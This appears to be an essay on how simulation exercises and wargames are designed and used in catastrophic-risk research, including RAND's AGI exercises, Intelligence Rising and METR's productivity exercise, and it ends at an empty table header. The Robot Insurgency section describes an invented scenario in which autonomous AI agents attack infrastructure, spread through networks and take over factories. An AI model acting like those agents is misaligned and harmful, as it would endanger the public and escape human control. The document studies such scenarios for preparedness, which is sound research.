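# Simulation games in catastrophic-risk research: how they are designed and debriefed, and what players learn

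## What a simulation exercise is and how one runs

A simulation exercise is an organised session in which people work through an imagined crisis, usually by playing the officials or experts who would handle it. Armies have trained officers this way for two centuries, and hospitals and emergency services do so routinely. In recent decades, people who study catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, nuclear war, climate breakdown and loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI), have also adopted the method, sometimes to train decision-makers and sometimes to do research.

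They do so because they lack the usual evidence. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past ones, but nobody has a record like that for nuclear wars, and the worst pandemics in history struck societies with different medicine and much slower travel. For AI, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) note in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that specialists still dispute the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. The team works at RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s. They expect governments to meet AGI mostly through sudden incidents that demand a response, and they argue that gaming helps when researchers do not yet know which factors matter or how they connect. Their colleague Rich Girven describes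 AI governance as a policy field that is "still largely speculative" and sees the exercises as a way to bring some experience into it.

The experience has limits. A researcher who watches ten groups of officials react to an invented virus may learn which questions they could not answer, but she learns nothing about how likely the virus is. William Schwabe, a RAND analyst, wrote in a 1994 encyclopedia entry that a good game yields better understanding, and that nobody should read its result as a forecast or a solution. The blog post *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009) and its companion posts discuss the entry.

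### Parts and formats

Every exercise starts from a scenario, an imagined situation with its starting facts and the developments the designers have planned. Players then take roles. The National Defense University's *Exercises* page defines role-playing as each participant responding from the point of view of an assigned position. Play usually runs in turns, each representing a moment or stretch of imagined time, in which players take in the news, argue and decide.

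During play the organisers hand out injects, new pieces of information that move the crisis along. There is a typical one in the script of *Dark Winter*, a 2001 smallpox exercise from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense. The players play the National Security Council on an imagined evening in December 2002. Only four of them (the president, the national security advisor, the health secretary and the head of the federal emergency agency) receive a memo listing the issues the meeting should settle, including policy on smallpox vaccine. The writers also prepared detailed background facts, such as the fastest rate at which the United States could draw on its emergency oil reserve, 4.3 million barrels a day.

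A facilitator runs the session and often plays a role in it. Adjudication means deciding what results from the players' actions. After play, the players take part in a debriefing, a guided discussion of what happened and what it means outside the game. Many designers think most of the learning happens there. Someone then writes an after-action report, which describes the exercise and its lessons and usually makes recommendations. The US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) divides the work into four stages, in which a team plans, prepares, conducts and then reports on each wargame.

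The formats differ mainly in how much of the crisis players act out rather than only discuss. In a tabletop exercise, they sit in a room and talk through what they would do, such as sending ambulances, but act out almost none of it. This format is cheap and suits senior people with little time.

In a role-play with adjudicated outcomes, players commit to actions, someone decides the consequences, and the next turn starts from the result. This is a game in the strict sense because the players' choices change what happens next.

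Designers can also use a computer model to calculate the consequences of players' decisions. Schwabe and his RAND colleague Robert Lempert did this for a domestic problem, the shift from throwaway packaging to recycling. Players from government and industry decided on regulations and investments. The model then calculated prices, quantities and each firm's profit or loss, which the players used to make their next decisions.

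The full-scale drill, at the far end, uses real people and real equipment, but parts of it are still imaginary. CIMSEC's *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?*, an article on a naval-affairs site, covers exercises at sea in which nobody fires a live missile at a friendly ship, so an umpire has to work out the damage afterwards. A real explosion would do its harm at once, so the delay before the umpire's ruling distorts the course of events that the crews are supposed to be practising.

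### Who decides what happens next

Adjudication comes in three main kinds, and designers often mix them.

In free adjudication, a person or a small control team decides by judgement what happens. William Jones, who spent decades on gaming at RAND, described a version of this in a 1985 note, which is summarised on the blog that published *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game*. Each team has a fixed period to write full instructions for its side, during which the game clock is stopped. The control team then collects the papers, decides what the ordered actions achieved and how far to move the clock forward, and writes a new scenario paper for the next round. The method can handle any idea a player comes up with, but its quality depends on how well the control team understands the way the world works.

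Rule-based adjudication replaces that judgement with a procedure fixed beforehand. In the CIMSEC article, the naval umpire rolls dice after a missile hits to determine how badly the ship is damaged. Anyone can inspect the rules, and two groups who make the same move face the same odds. But somebody has to set those odds. A navy can base them on test firings and old battles, whereas the designer of a game about runaway AI has nothing comparable and must guess.

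In matrix adjudication, which the American game designer Chris Engle devised in the late 1980s, players argue about whether an action would succeed. A player states an action, the result she wants and the reasons it should work. The other players give reasons it might fail. The facilitator weighs the arguments and either rules directly or sets a target for a dice roll. For example, a player running a health ministry might say, "We close the airports, and this gives us two weeks, because the outbreak is still abroad and our border police have rehearsed it." A rival objects that thousands of travellers landed yesterday. The facilitator finds the objection strong and requires a high roll. This method needs no table of odds and draws on whatever the players know, but a persuasive player may succeed with a weak plan.

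### Where the method came from

Simulation exercises began with the Prussian Kriegsspiel ("war game"). Georg Leopold von Reisswitz showed an early version to the king in 1812, and his son, an artillery officer, published a set of rules in 1824 in which officers moved blocks over a map while an umpire used dice and tables to work out losses. In the 1870s Julius von Verdy du Vernois, another Prussian officer, originated free adjudication by dropping most of the tables and letting an experienced umpire decide. In the mid-1950s the social scientists Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier applied the idea to politics at RAND, where teams played the governments of the Cold War. The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading figure in the crisis games that followed, held that a game needs at least two sides that decide separately and cannot see each other's plans, because bluff, misreading and bargaining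 appear only under those conditions. Schools and universities developed a different branch, the "participatory simulation", in which learners act as parts of a system. In the late 1990s Vanessa Colella, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave pupils small wearable computers that passed a virtual virus from one to another as they met. The pupils then had to work out from their own infections how the disease spread.

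### Inside one session: RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND's current AI exercises are among the best documented in the field, and Robot Insurgency is a good one to follow from start to finish. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in the spring of 2025. A session lasts two hours, takes ten to sixteen players and requires no preparation. The designers kept it light so they could repeat it with many kinds of people, because they thought a wide range of experience was valuable when so much about AGI is unknown.

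The players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that prepares advice for the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes it. Each player represents the interests and responsibilities of an office, without having to imitate a real official. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are much as they are today unless told otherwise.

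In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a cyberattack that has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar reports are coming in from around the world, and nobody knows who is behind the attack. The players question the expert, and the facilitator leads them through their goals, their options and the possible consequences of each option.

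The second turn takes place about a week later in game time. Investigators have established that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer networks worldwide and have begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate, and no one knows their goals. The committee has to advise the president again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first-turn advice in hindsight, which is the nearest thing to a debriefing in the published design.

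A dedicated notetaker records the whole discussion. Notetakers listen for the issues that decide the players' judgements, the capabilities and plans players ask for, and the needs they only imply. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from the different runs and write the after-action report.

Robot Insurgency has no adjudication, so the second turn brings the same news about the AI agents whatever the committee recommends in the first. Strictly speaking, this makes it a tabletop exercise with role-play and not a game, though RAND uses both terms for the series. It would not be a game under Schelling's definition either, because it has only one team.

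The reason for this goes back to the format on which RAND modelled the series. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe a project for the US Air Force on the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. They wanted to know how the people who prepare policy in Washington were thinking about the problem, and they considered several other ways of finding out:

- They rejected a review of published work because it would cover only the few people who publish.
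- Long interviews would have taken too much time.
- A questionnaire would have depended on its wording, and its percentages would have suggested a precision that a hand-picked sample could not support.
- They also considered a two-sided game, with one team as the United States and another as a new nuclear power. Here the trouble was that each run might go its own way, which would make it hard to compare the players' strategies. Running the game would also have distracted the researchers from watching.

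More than 200 people took part in the exercises, in groups of 6 to 12, across four scenarios set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Within each scenario, every group faced the same crisis.

Each of those exercises had three steps, and after each one the group wrote a decision memo to the president. On "The Day Of", the players faced a critical change in the nuclear situation. On "The Day After", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The organisers then moved the players back to "The Day Before", months or years earlier, and asked what the United States should do now to make such a crisis less likely or less damaging. RAND kept this last step as it applied the method to other subjects. The exercise in *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996), about a crisis between Iran and the United States, was run six times in the first half of 1995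 with over 170 participants in all, and it also ended by going back to the day before. *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* argues that this step sets the method apart from other crisis exercises.

The AI exercises keep it only in part. Smith and colleagues write that "in some iterations" they ask teams to "backcast", or consider what someone could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the events. At least two of the four Robot Insurgency sessions included this. In a session without it, the players never debate what to do today. Instead, the analysts infer afterwards that if players kept wishing for some capability, the government might do well to start building it. This is reasonable, but players who had to weigh the capability against its cost might have dropped the idea.

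### The scale of the series and what the reports contain

The short format has let RAND run many sessions. One 2026 RAND report draws on 26 sessions held between June 2025 and February 2026 across five scenarios, including a European energy crisis and one about business and civil society. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, cover ten sessions with 119 participants, who dealt with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven more, on a Chinese influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI and ends in physical attacks. Including the four runs of Robot Insurgency, the four reports cover 47 sessions. On its page for the *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND puts its total in the hundreds.

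The format has also been used in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a rival developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download and run, so the ministers' influence over FlowGPT's maker was now of little use.

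These reports all cover much the same things: the issues players argued over, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans (RAND calls them playbooks) they wanted written in advance. The Robot Insurgency report lists seven issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. The leading issue is attribution, meaning who launched the attack, which players were almost certain to raise because the scenario hid the culprit. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Because they could not do both, they looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

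Robot Insurgency players asked for ways to shut down particular robots and vehicles without switching off everything, communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised, and a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up in advance. They did not agree on how to strike back at the agents, and their suggestions ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two sessions that discussed the role of the public, some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment the country needed, and the groups did not settle the question. In the Viral Uplift sessions, the players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The European officials wanted agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Without these thresholds, according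 to Shamir and colleagues, the officials spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding to it.

Of the 50 players in Smith and colleagues' exercises, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth session consisted entirely of officials, while the third had one government staff member and eleven think-tank analysts, nine of them junior. The organisers chose participants for their background and, like Millot and colleagues in 1993, did not aim for a random sample. A phrase like "participants in all exercises" is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since it means only that a point came up in all four sessions.

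No one has yet tested in the published runs whether the things players asked for would have helped them. Smith and colleagues propose running the scenario again with some of those requests granted, for instance by giving players the means to trace the attack quickly from the start.

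## The view that games reveal what planners have not thought of

RAND's reports consist largely of lists of issues, capabilities and plans. An analyst could draw up such lists alone, without taking two hours from each of fifty people. Anyone who thinks games reveal something new has to explain why the analyst's lists would be worse.

The best-known explanation comes from Schelling's 1987 essay "The Role of War Games and Exercises". The economics blog Conversable Economist quoted its central passage at length in *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020). Schelling began with the ordinary reasons for using games. They hold people's attention, and players memorise the streets of Berlin faster than they would from a map. Players can also try out a policy they would not yet propose in earnest, or mock their own agency's policy, with little risk to themselves. But he conceded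 that none of this gives a game access to insights that ordinary analysis could not reach in principle. To argue that games can offer such insights, he proposed what he called an impossibility theorem, which holds that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

Taken alone, this is close to a truism, and it proves less than Schelling wanted. It shows that an analyst needs ideas from outside her own head, but a colleague who reads her draft could provide those too. Schelling claimed that games yield insights people could not get from analysis, reflection or discussion. Games seem to add an opponent who sees your actions and has to guess your intentions. Schelling's example was the American blockade of Cuba in 1962, where even the choice between the words "blockade" and "quarantine" sent a message to Moscow. A planner who orders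 a blockade knows what she means by it, so she has trouble guessing how it looks to someone who does not know and has reasons to distrust her. In a game, that person is in the next room and may well misread her. Afterwards they can compare what she meant with what he thought she meant.

The blog instead interprets the same remark as a defence of structured economic analysis. It argues that even a simple model of supply and demand makes you go through the possible reasons for a price change, including some you would otherwise have missed. If this is right, the benefit comes from having a structure, and a game is only one way to provide it. But a model can only prompt its user within the categories somebody has built into it, whereas an opponent in a game can do something that fits none of them.

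### What the Berlin games turned up

Schelling had real games in mind. In the early 1960s he took part in a series about Berlin, then the most likely place for a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) is the archive record of a game held from 8 to 11 September 1961. Officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House formed two teams of about four people and played four moves with free adjudication.

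Schelling described the results of the series to the broadcaster WGBH in 1986. The organisers had built an early game around the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and missiles, because they expected a war over Berlin to turn nuclear almost at once. Over many games, hardly anything happened there. The control teams fed players false reports about the other side to provoke them, but this rarely worked. Schelling put this down to the caution of senior American officials, who assumed that the Soviets were just as cautious. The result surprised the games' designers, but it showed them only how their players behaved. Whether officials would hold back in the same way in a real crisis is disputed.

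Players also found that speed could make up for size, though an analyst could have worked this out on paper. If they could not get a platoon to a confrontation within 24 hours, they needed a company, and if no company could arrive within 72 hours, they needed an even larger force.

The most persuasive example is a game that American, British, French and German players played together to test a new procedure. Their governments had agreed that a crisis would pass through stages, and had decided beforehand what to do in each. After two and a half days, everybody agreed that the main effect of the procedure was that players argued about which stage they were in instead of what to do next, using the same arguments as before. The four governments had apparently approved the procedure without foreseeing this. The problem is easy to see in hindsight, but it took players with different interests,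 each wanting a different stage, to reveal it.

Officials in RAND's recent European exercises wanted agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Going by the Berlin experience, officials with such thresholds might have spent their time debating whether the incident had crossed them. That is a reason to play the crisis again with thresholds in place before relying on them, not a reason to do without them.

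Claims that a game produced a new idea need to be checked against the dates of earlier proposals. RAND's brochure *A focus on gaming for research* traces the idea of the "hotline" between Washington and Moscow to a RAND game in 1961. Steven Miller, writing for the Stanley Center (2020), says that somebody had proposed such a link, without success, as early as 1958. In his account, the idea became attractive after the Cuban missile crisis showed both leaderships how dangerous slow communication was. The game may have helped to spread the idea, but it did not produce it.

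Organisers could settle such questions with fairly little effort by asking a few experts, before play, to list every problem and option they could think of, and then comparing that list with what the players came up with. None of the accounts of particular games discussed here includes such a list, so the judgement that a game revealed something new rests on the memory of people who already know how the game turned out.

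### Living through the story

Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, who worked at the research organisation CNA, give a different account of how play produces ideas. Their *Why Wargaming Works* (2011) compares a game with a novel. A reader believes the story for a moment and then sorts fact from fiction, and the sorting depends on whether she can or must act on what she has read. Usually she doesn't have to. A player must act on what she hears, in front of other people, and then face the consequences, so she holds on to the imagined world for longer and takes more of it away with her. Perla and McGrady call what she gains a "synthetic experience". CNA still promotes the discovery view, and its *What Extraordinary Games Are Actually About* (2025) lists "uncovering unknowns" among the true purposes of games.

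They distinguish the presented narrative, which the designers write, from the constructed narrative, which the players create through their decisions and explanations. New ideas come from the constructed narrative because nobody has written it in advance. Players who have taken responsibility for part of it also find it harder to dismiss an unlikely disaster as not worth preparing for.

The psychological evidence Perla and McGrady offer is thin. In one experiment, students read either a plain account of how George Washington became president or a version that made the outcome seem uncertain. Those who read the second version took longer to confirm that he was the first president, though all the students knew it. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much", since the experiment measured a brief hesitation in readers and their claim is about lasting insight in players.

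Their warnings are more useful because they limit Schelling's argument. One failure, which they call the sanitary fantasy, occurs when designers leave out events that reflect badly on their own side. They doubt that anyone designing a strategic game about the Iraq war would have included the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which changed how the Arab world saw the United States. Adding an opposing team does not fully solve this, because its members have a worldview too and the controllers' preconceptions affect everybody. An opponent can supply an idea that would never occur to a player, but people from the same profession may all miss the same idea.

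### When a game is worth running, and which kind

A game takes far more effort than a discussion, so it matters when the effort pays. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, took up the question in a 1996 essay, "What Can You Learn from a Game?". According to Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, he thought role-play suited problems where the stakes justify the expense but the complexity defeats standard methods, and he set three conditions:

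- The outcome depends on decisions that several parties make in response to one another.
- Nobody knows the full range of choices open to them.
- Large, complex organisations may have to work together.

They add, drawing on the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that the situation should involve large changes and conflict between the decision-makers. When change is small, people can extrapolate from the past. Conflict matters for Schelling's reason, since players who want to beat each other look for moves that others have overlooked.

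A competition between countries and companies to build advanced AI meets all five conditions. An earthquake meets fewer, because it does not react to rescuers' decisions.

"Reveal" can also mean several things, each of which calls for a different game design. Elizabeth Bartels, a gaming specialist at RAND, distinguished four types of policy game in 2020. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) summarise them in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. A system exploration game draws out experts' ideas of how a problem works and how it may develop. An alternative conditions game tests how players' decisions change with their circumstances. In an innovation game, players look for options that break with current practice. In an evaluation game, someone judges players' actions against a standard.

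Schelling's argument applies best to innovation games and partly to system exploration games. In system exploration games, the organisers learn what experts believe about the world, and those beliefs may be wrong. When such a game yields something new, it is often a disagreement among the experts or a gap in their knowledge. This is useful, but it does not show how a rival government would act.

### How Intelligence Rising works

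Intelligence Rising is the longest-running game about advanced AI with a published record, and its designers want it both to teach players and to explore possible futures. It grew out of a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, which "did not end well", according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). One of the three, Shahar Avin, worked at CSER.

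For about two years Avin and his collaborators ran the game with almost no rules, in more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. Players chose roles and did whatever they liked, and the facilitator decided what followed. To get beyond the obvious, the designers told players that about one action in ten should be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening in reality. Players took up topics ranging from chip supply to AI and religion. But the designers found it hard to identify patterns across such different stories, so from 2019 they added structure. In general, when players have complete freedom, organisers cannot tell which results would recur. Adding rules makes sessions comparable, but some results then recur because of the rules.

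In the structured game, players form four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A session takes about four hours. Each turn represents two years, and a game usually covers ten to fourteen years. In each turn, the teams negotiate, then each commits to its actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all the actions at once.

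A team may take two policy actions a turn, which can be anything the players can describe, from a tax to a blockade. The limit makes attention scarce, as it is in a real government. The team also allocates its AI researchers and computing power, represented as dice, to projects on a technology tree, a chart on which each advance opens up later ones. Dice rolls determine whether the research succeeds. A team can keep its actions or research secret, and the facilitator then tells it the results privately.

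Each team has scores for four resources: soft power (influence), hard power (military strength), cyber power and budget. The facilitator uses them to decide whether policy actions succeed, and the results change the scores. Products can create "concerns", such as disinformation or unemployment, and if nobody deals with them, global stability falls from its starting level of 7 out of 10. The top of the tree is radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

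In one invented turn, set in 2028, Alphabet's players spend the negotiation assuring the American government that safety is their priority. The teams then write their orders.

- The US government publicly founds a safety institute with Alphabet and secretly strengthens its defences against hacking.
- Alphabet opens a laboratory in Paris to attract researchers and lobbies against a privacy law. It keeps its research secret and puts all five of its dice into the next level of the tree, leaving none for safety.
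- The Chinese government publicly subsidises chip factories and secretly orders its hackers into Alphabet's network.
- Tencent pays for university scholarships, sets up a data-sharing scheme with hospitals, and spends its dice on software that replaces call-centre staff.

Alphabet rolls well and reaches the next level. For the break-in, the facilitator compares China's cyber power with Alphabet's and decides what roll China needs. The Chinese team makes the roll. Everybody then hears about the institute, the laboratory, the factories and the call-centre workers who have lost their jobs, which lowers stability to 6. Only the Chinese players hear that Alphabet is a level ahead and has spent nothing on safety.

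In the next turn they face a choice that nobody wrote into the scenario. If they expose Alphabet, they admit to spying. If they keep quiet, they can steal more or push Tencent to catch up, while the Americans go on trusting a partner that is deceiving them. They could also propose a treaty with inspections of every laboratory, and the Americans would have to guess why Beijing suddenly wanted them. An analyst might foresee any one of these moves but is less likely to foresee the combination, because it came from four groups who each knew something the others did not.

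### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games that three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, ran between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours. Some groups met in person and others online. The hosts included AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student groups, and these games usually had 8 to 12 players. Five games at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about AI risk, had 20 to 60 players each.

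The facilitators had filled in a form about how play went for 17 of the 43 games. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any games, gave each facilitator his own forms as a reminder. Each facilitator then answered three agreed questions in writing, alone, and the three sorted their answers into groups in a joint session. The question about recurring storylines and behaviour produced twelve patterns. The study links most of them to particular game rules, which helps in judging what the players contributed.

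| What the facilitators saw repeatedly | Rules and features that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Widespread spying and hacking, with public denials | Cyber power score; secret actions |
| Several teams reaching the final technology on the last turn | Conditions for victory; a separate safety roll for each team |
| Companies racing, and praising safety while neglecting it | Research dice; conditions for victory |
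| The runner-up attacking the leader | Conditions for victory; power scores |
| Teams splitting into an American and a Chinese bloc | Choice of two governments and their companies as teams |
| Conflict over Taiwan, seldom decisive | Hard power score; computing supply |
| Late cooperation, led by governments, and frequent cheating on agreements | An optional secret choice to comply or defect |
| Slow government policy and falling stability | Concerns; stability score |
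| Elections disrupting American strategy | An election roll every second turn |
| Bargaining between Washington and companies over autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons as a step on the tree |
| Teams hoarding researchers, data and chips | Research capacity score |
| Supply disruptions that slow AI and breed mistrust | Open-ended actions that cut a rival's research capacity |

Some of these patterns would hardly surprise anyone who had read the rules. For example, American players worry about elections, and the game holds one every second turn. The designers say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early, so slow government is partly built into it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think specialists in international relations would expect many of the patterns.

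Other observations are better candidates for discovery. The facilitators were surprised how often one bloc led in AI research late in the game while the other led in hacking, so that a theft on the last turn could overturn years of careful work. They also noticed that players found a build-up of cyber power more destabilising than a build-up of armies, perhaps because armies grow in public. No team in the games they observed delayed releasing radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly gave the team that choice in almost every game and many players knew the arguments for caution. Players sometimes agreed to stop before anyone had built the technology, and those games tended to go better.

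The refusal to delay is striking but hard to interpret. By that point the session was nearly over and a rival was often about to win. A player who waited would have lost the race in the last ten minutes, with no later turns in which to benefit from waiting. Players may also have wanted to see how the story ended. Real executives would face the same rival, but they would have to live in the world afterwards. Continuing play for several turns after the release would help to separate these explanations.

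The facilitators say that running the games changed their own minds, and because they had studied the subject for years, this is the study's most direct evidence of discovery. They became more worried that a government about to lose the race would attack. They concluded that a good outcome often requires a prior agreement that the winner will leave the losing side's independence and system of government alone. They also grew more willing to accept a Chinese "win" on those terms, though they describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. The fear that a rival's coming advantage will provoke an attack is one of the oldest ideas in the study of war, but repeated play seems to have persuaded the facilitators that it belonged near the centre of AI policy.

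Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The same three people designed the game, decided during play what happened and then wrote the paper, so they may have pushed the stories in particular directions, knowingly or not. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and their memories of the games are not independent because they compared notes over the years. Most groups came through word of mouth among people already interested in AI, and at least 39 of the 43 games included players who worked in the field or were training to. These players could make realistic moves, but they were also likely to share the designers' worries before they played.

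The facilitators observed that the team playing China was generally more consistent and responsible about risk than the team playing the United States. But most players came from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese officials. The pattern therefore shows how educated Westerners interested in AI imagine the Chinese government, and is weak evidence about the government itself.

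Some developments also never came up in play, and players doubted some possibilities that did. The designers cast players as large established companies, but small start-ups went on to produce many of the leading systems. The designers also did not specifically anticipate the sudden popularity of ChatGPT. Players often resisted the idea that a single company might grow rich enough to dominate the future, which the facilitators thought might reflect either realism or a failure of imagination. The designers deliberately set the technology tree to advance faster than their own median estimates so that players would consider that possibility, and as of 2024 actual progress had stayed surprisingly close to that pace. They made that choice before anyone played, so the close match did not come from playing the game.

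### Games as raw material for a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used about 25 tabletop exercises in writing its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research within a few years, while the United States and China race each other. *AI 2027* also draws on trends in computing and AI performance and on comments from more than a hundred readers.

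This is a sensible way to use exercises, since a forecaster who must say what a government will do next can watch people play that government. It also makes the exercise's contribution hard to identify. A plot turn that came up in an exercise may have gone into the scenario because it surprised the writers or because it matched what they already expected, and the published story would look the same either way.

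### Three researchers play themselves

In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a two-hour exercise without much of what Schelling thought essential. It had no opposing team and no invented characters. Kwa (2026) had one manager and two researchers play themselves, with their current projects. They imagined that METR had AI agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours, meaning that the agents succeed half the time on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person 200 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks of 40 hours. The rest of the world still had the technology of February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR expected to have such agents in 12 to 18 months and wanted to learn how its work would change.

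Each turn represented half a working day and took fifteen minutes, five for a meeting and ten to act out about five hours of work. The players recorded in a shared spreadsheet what they and their agents were doing each hour. Where a task had no clear test of success, Kwa decided how well the agents had done. The players completed four turns, or two simulated days.

Most people there estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they would have with the tools of February 2026, completing one to two weeks' work in two days. Kwa warns against relying on the figure, because players may have been optimistic about how much they would finish and the gain would differ between teams. He still derives a rule of thumb from it. The imagined agents had about 17 times the time horizon of the real ones (200 divided by 12). If that makes work three times as fast, then speed grows roughly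 as the time horizon to the power 0.39, because 17 to the power 0.39 is about 3. The upper estimate of five gives an exponent of about 0.57, so the rule is very sensitive to a guess players made at the end of a two-hour session.

Kwa finds the other observations more interesting. Agents carried out ideas as soon as the players had them, so the players spent their time understanding results. On the second day, one researcher was fully occupied with following what his colleagues' agents had built. The players also had to plan their projects so that the agents had long, well-defined jobs to do overnight. From this Kwa sketched a future research project that would take about 42 days but include only about eight hours of work by agents. The rest of the time would go to experiments, human testers, reviewers and the companies whose models METR studies. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, suggested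 that agents might predict what reviewers would say, so that a researcher could improve a draft many times before sending it to anyone.

An analyst would have reached some of this without playing. Engineers have long known that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the overall speed, and Cunningham writes that he ran into the other bottlenecks very quickly just by thinking it through. The overnight scheduling problem and the idea of predicted reviews look more like products of the exercise, since they came from people who had to fill the next row of a spreadsheet and had nothing suitable to put in it. The players could not learn how such agents would really fail, because they and Kwa made up everything the agents did. METR will be able to check the estimate against its own work records when agents of that kind arrive, whereas a game about nuclear war could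 be checked against events only if such a war occurred.

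## The view that games can be run as experiments

Kwa's estimate of a three- to fivefold speed-up came from one session with three players. Three other researchers might have estimated twofold or tenfold. Intelligence Rising has the advantage of 43 runs, but its facilitators did not set out to vary one rule while holding the rest fixed.

Some political scientists want to treat a game as a laboratory experiment. They fix one scenario, run it many times, and change a single feature in randomly chosen runs. If enough groups play and those with the change behave differently from those without it, the change is probably the cause. This is a strict form of what Elizabeth Bartels at RAND calls the alternative conditions game.

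Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018), in *Next-generation wargames*, argued that cheap game-making software and cloud computing now let researchers collect large datasets from human players for others to analyse and try to reproduce. They started from what Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues call the "complexity-scarcity gap", which is that international crises are too complicated to model from theory and too rare to study with statistics. Ordinary games fill this gap poorly. Reddie (2024) lists their weaknesses as data: hard-to-repeat sessions, unrepresentative players, dependence on the control team's judgement and the sponsor's wishes, and designers who treat their games as private property.

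### What the method requires

RAND has proposed rerunning Robot Insurgency with some of the players' requests granted, and the rerun could serve as an experiment. RAND would toss a coin before each session. If it landed heads, the expert would tell the committee that investigators can trace the attack within hours, and if it landed tails, nobody would know who was responsible, as in the original game. RAND would then count how many committees in each group recommended calling Beijing.

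Assigning the tracing tool by coin toss matters because groups differ, as RAND's all-official session and its session of mostly junior analysts did. If the organisers gave the tool only to the officials, nobody could tell whether the tool or the officials' experience had changed the advice. With random assignment, the two sets of groups still differ, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

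The sessions must also be alike in everything else, so experimenters use the same briefing, the same time limits, and a script the facilitator must follow. They decide in advance what they will count, because a researcher who defines "escalation" after reading fifty transcripts can nearly always find a definition under which the two sets of sessions differ.

Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, add that games should be neutral. Players should have attractive options that would contradict the researchers' hypothesis as well as options that would support it. Neutrality was hard to achieve because, in early tests, even a superficial resemblance between an invented country and a real one changed how people played. The team therefore drew a map unlike any real region and avoided making any country red.

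### Hacking the other side's nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used the method to study whether cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely, a question with almost no public record. Many scholars expect a government that fears losing control of its weapons to use them early. Others think the uncertainty would make leaders cautious. A third possibility is that the danger comes from the attacker becoming overconfident.

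The International Crisis Wargame had 580 players in 115 teams, who played online or in person at places including the US Naval War College, Norway and Argentina. More than half the players had at least fifteen years' professional experience. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which is in dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. The neighbour seizes the region in the first scenario, and invades and readies its nuclear forces in the second.

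The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions, which differed only in the content of two handouts. The team learned from one handout whether it could break into the neighbour's nuclear command system and block a launch, and from the other whether the neighbour could do the same to Our State. For each scenario, the team then wrote a single response plan and marked its choices on a list of sixteen actions.

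| Who can block the other's nuclear launch | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
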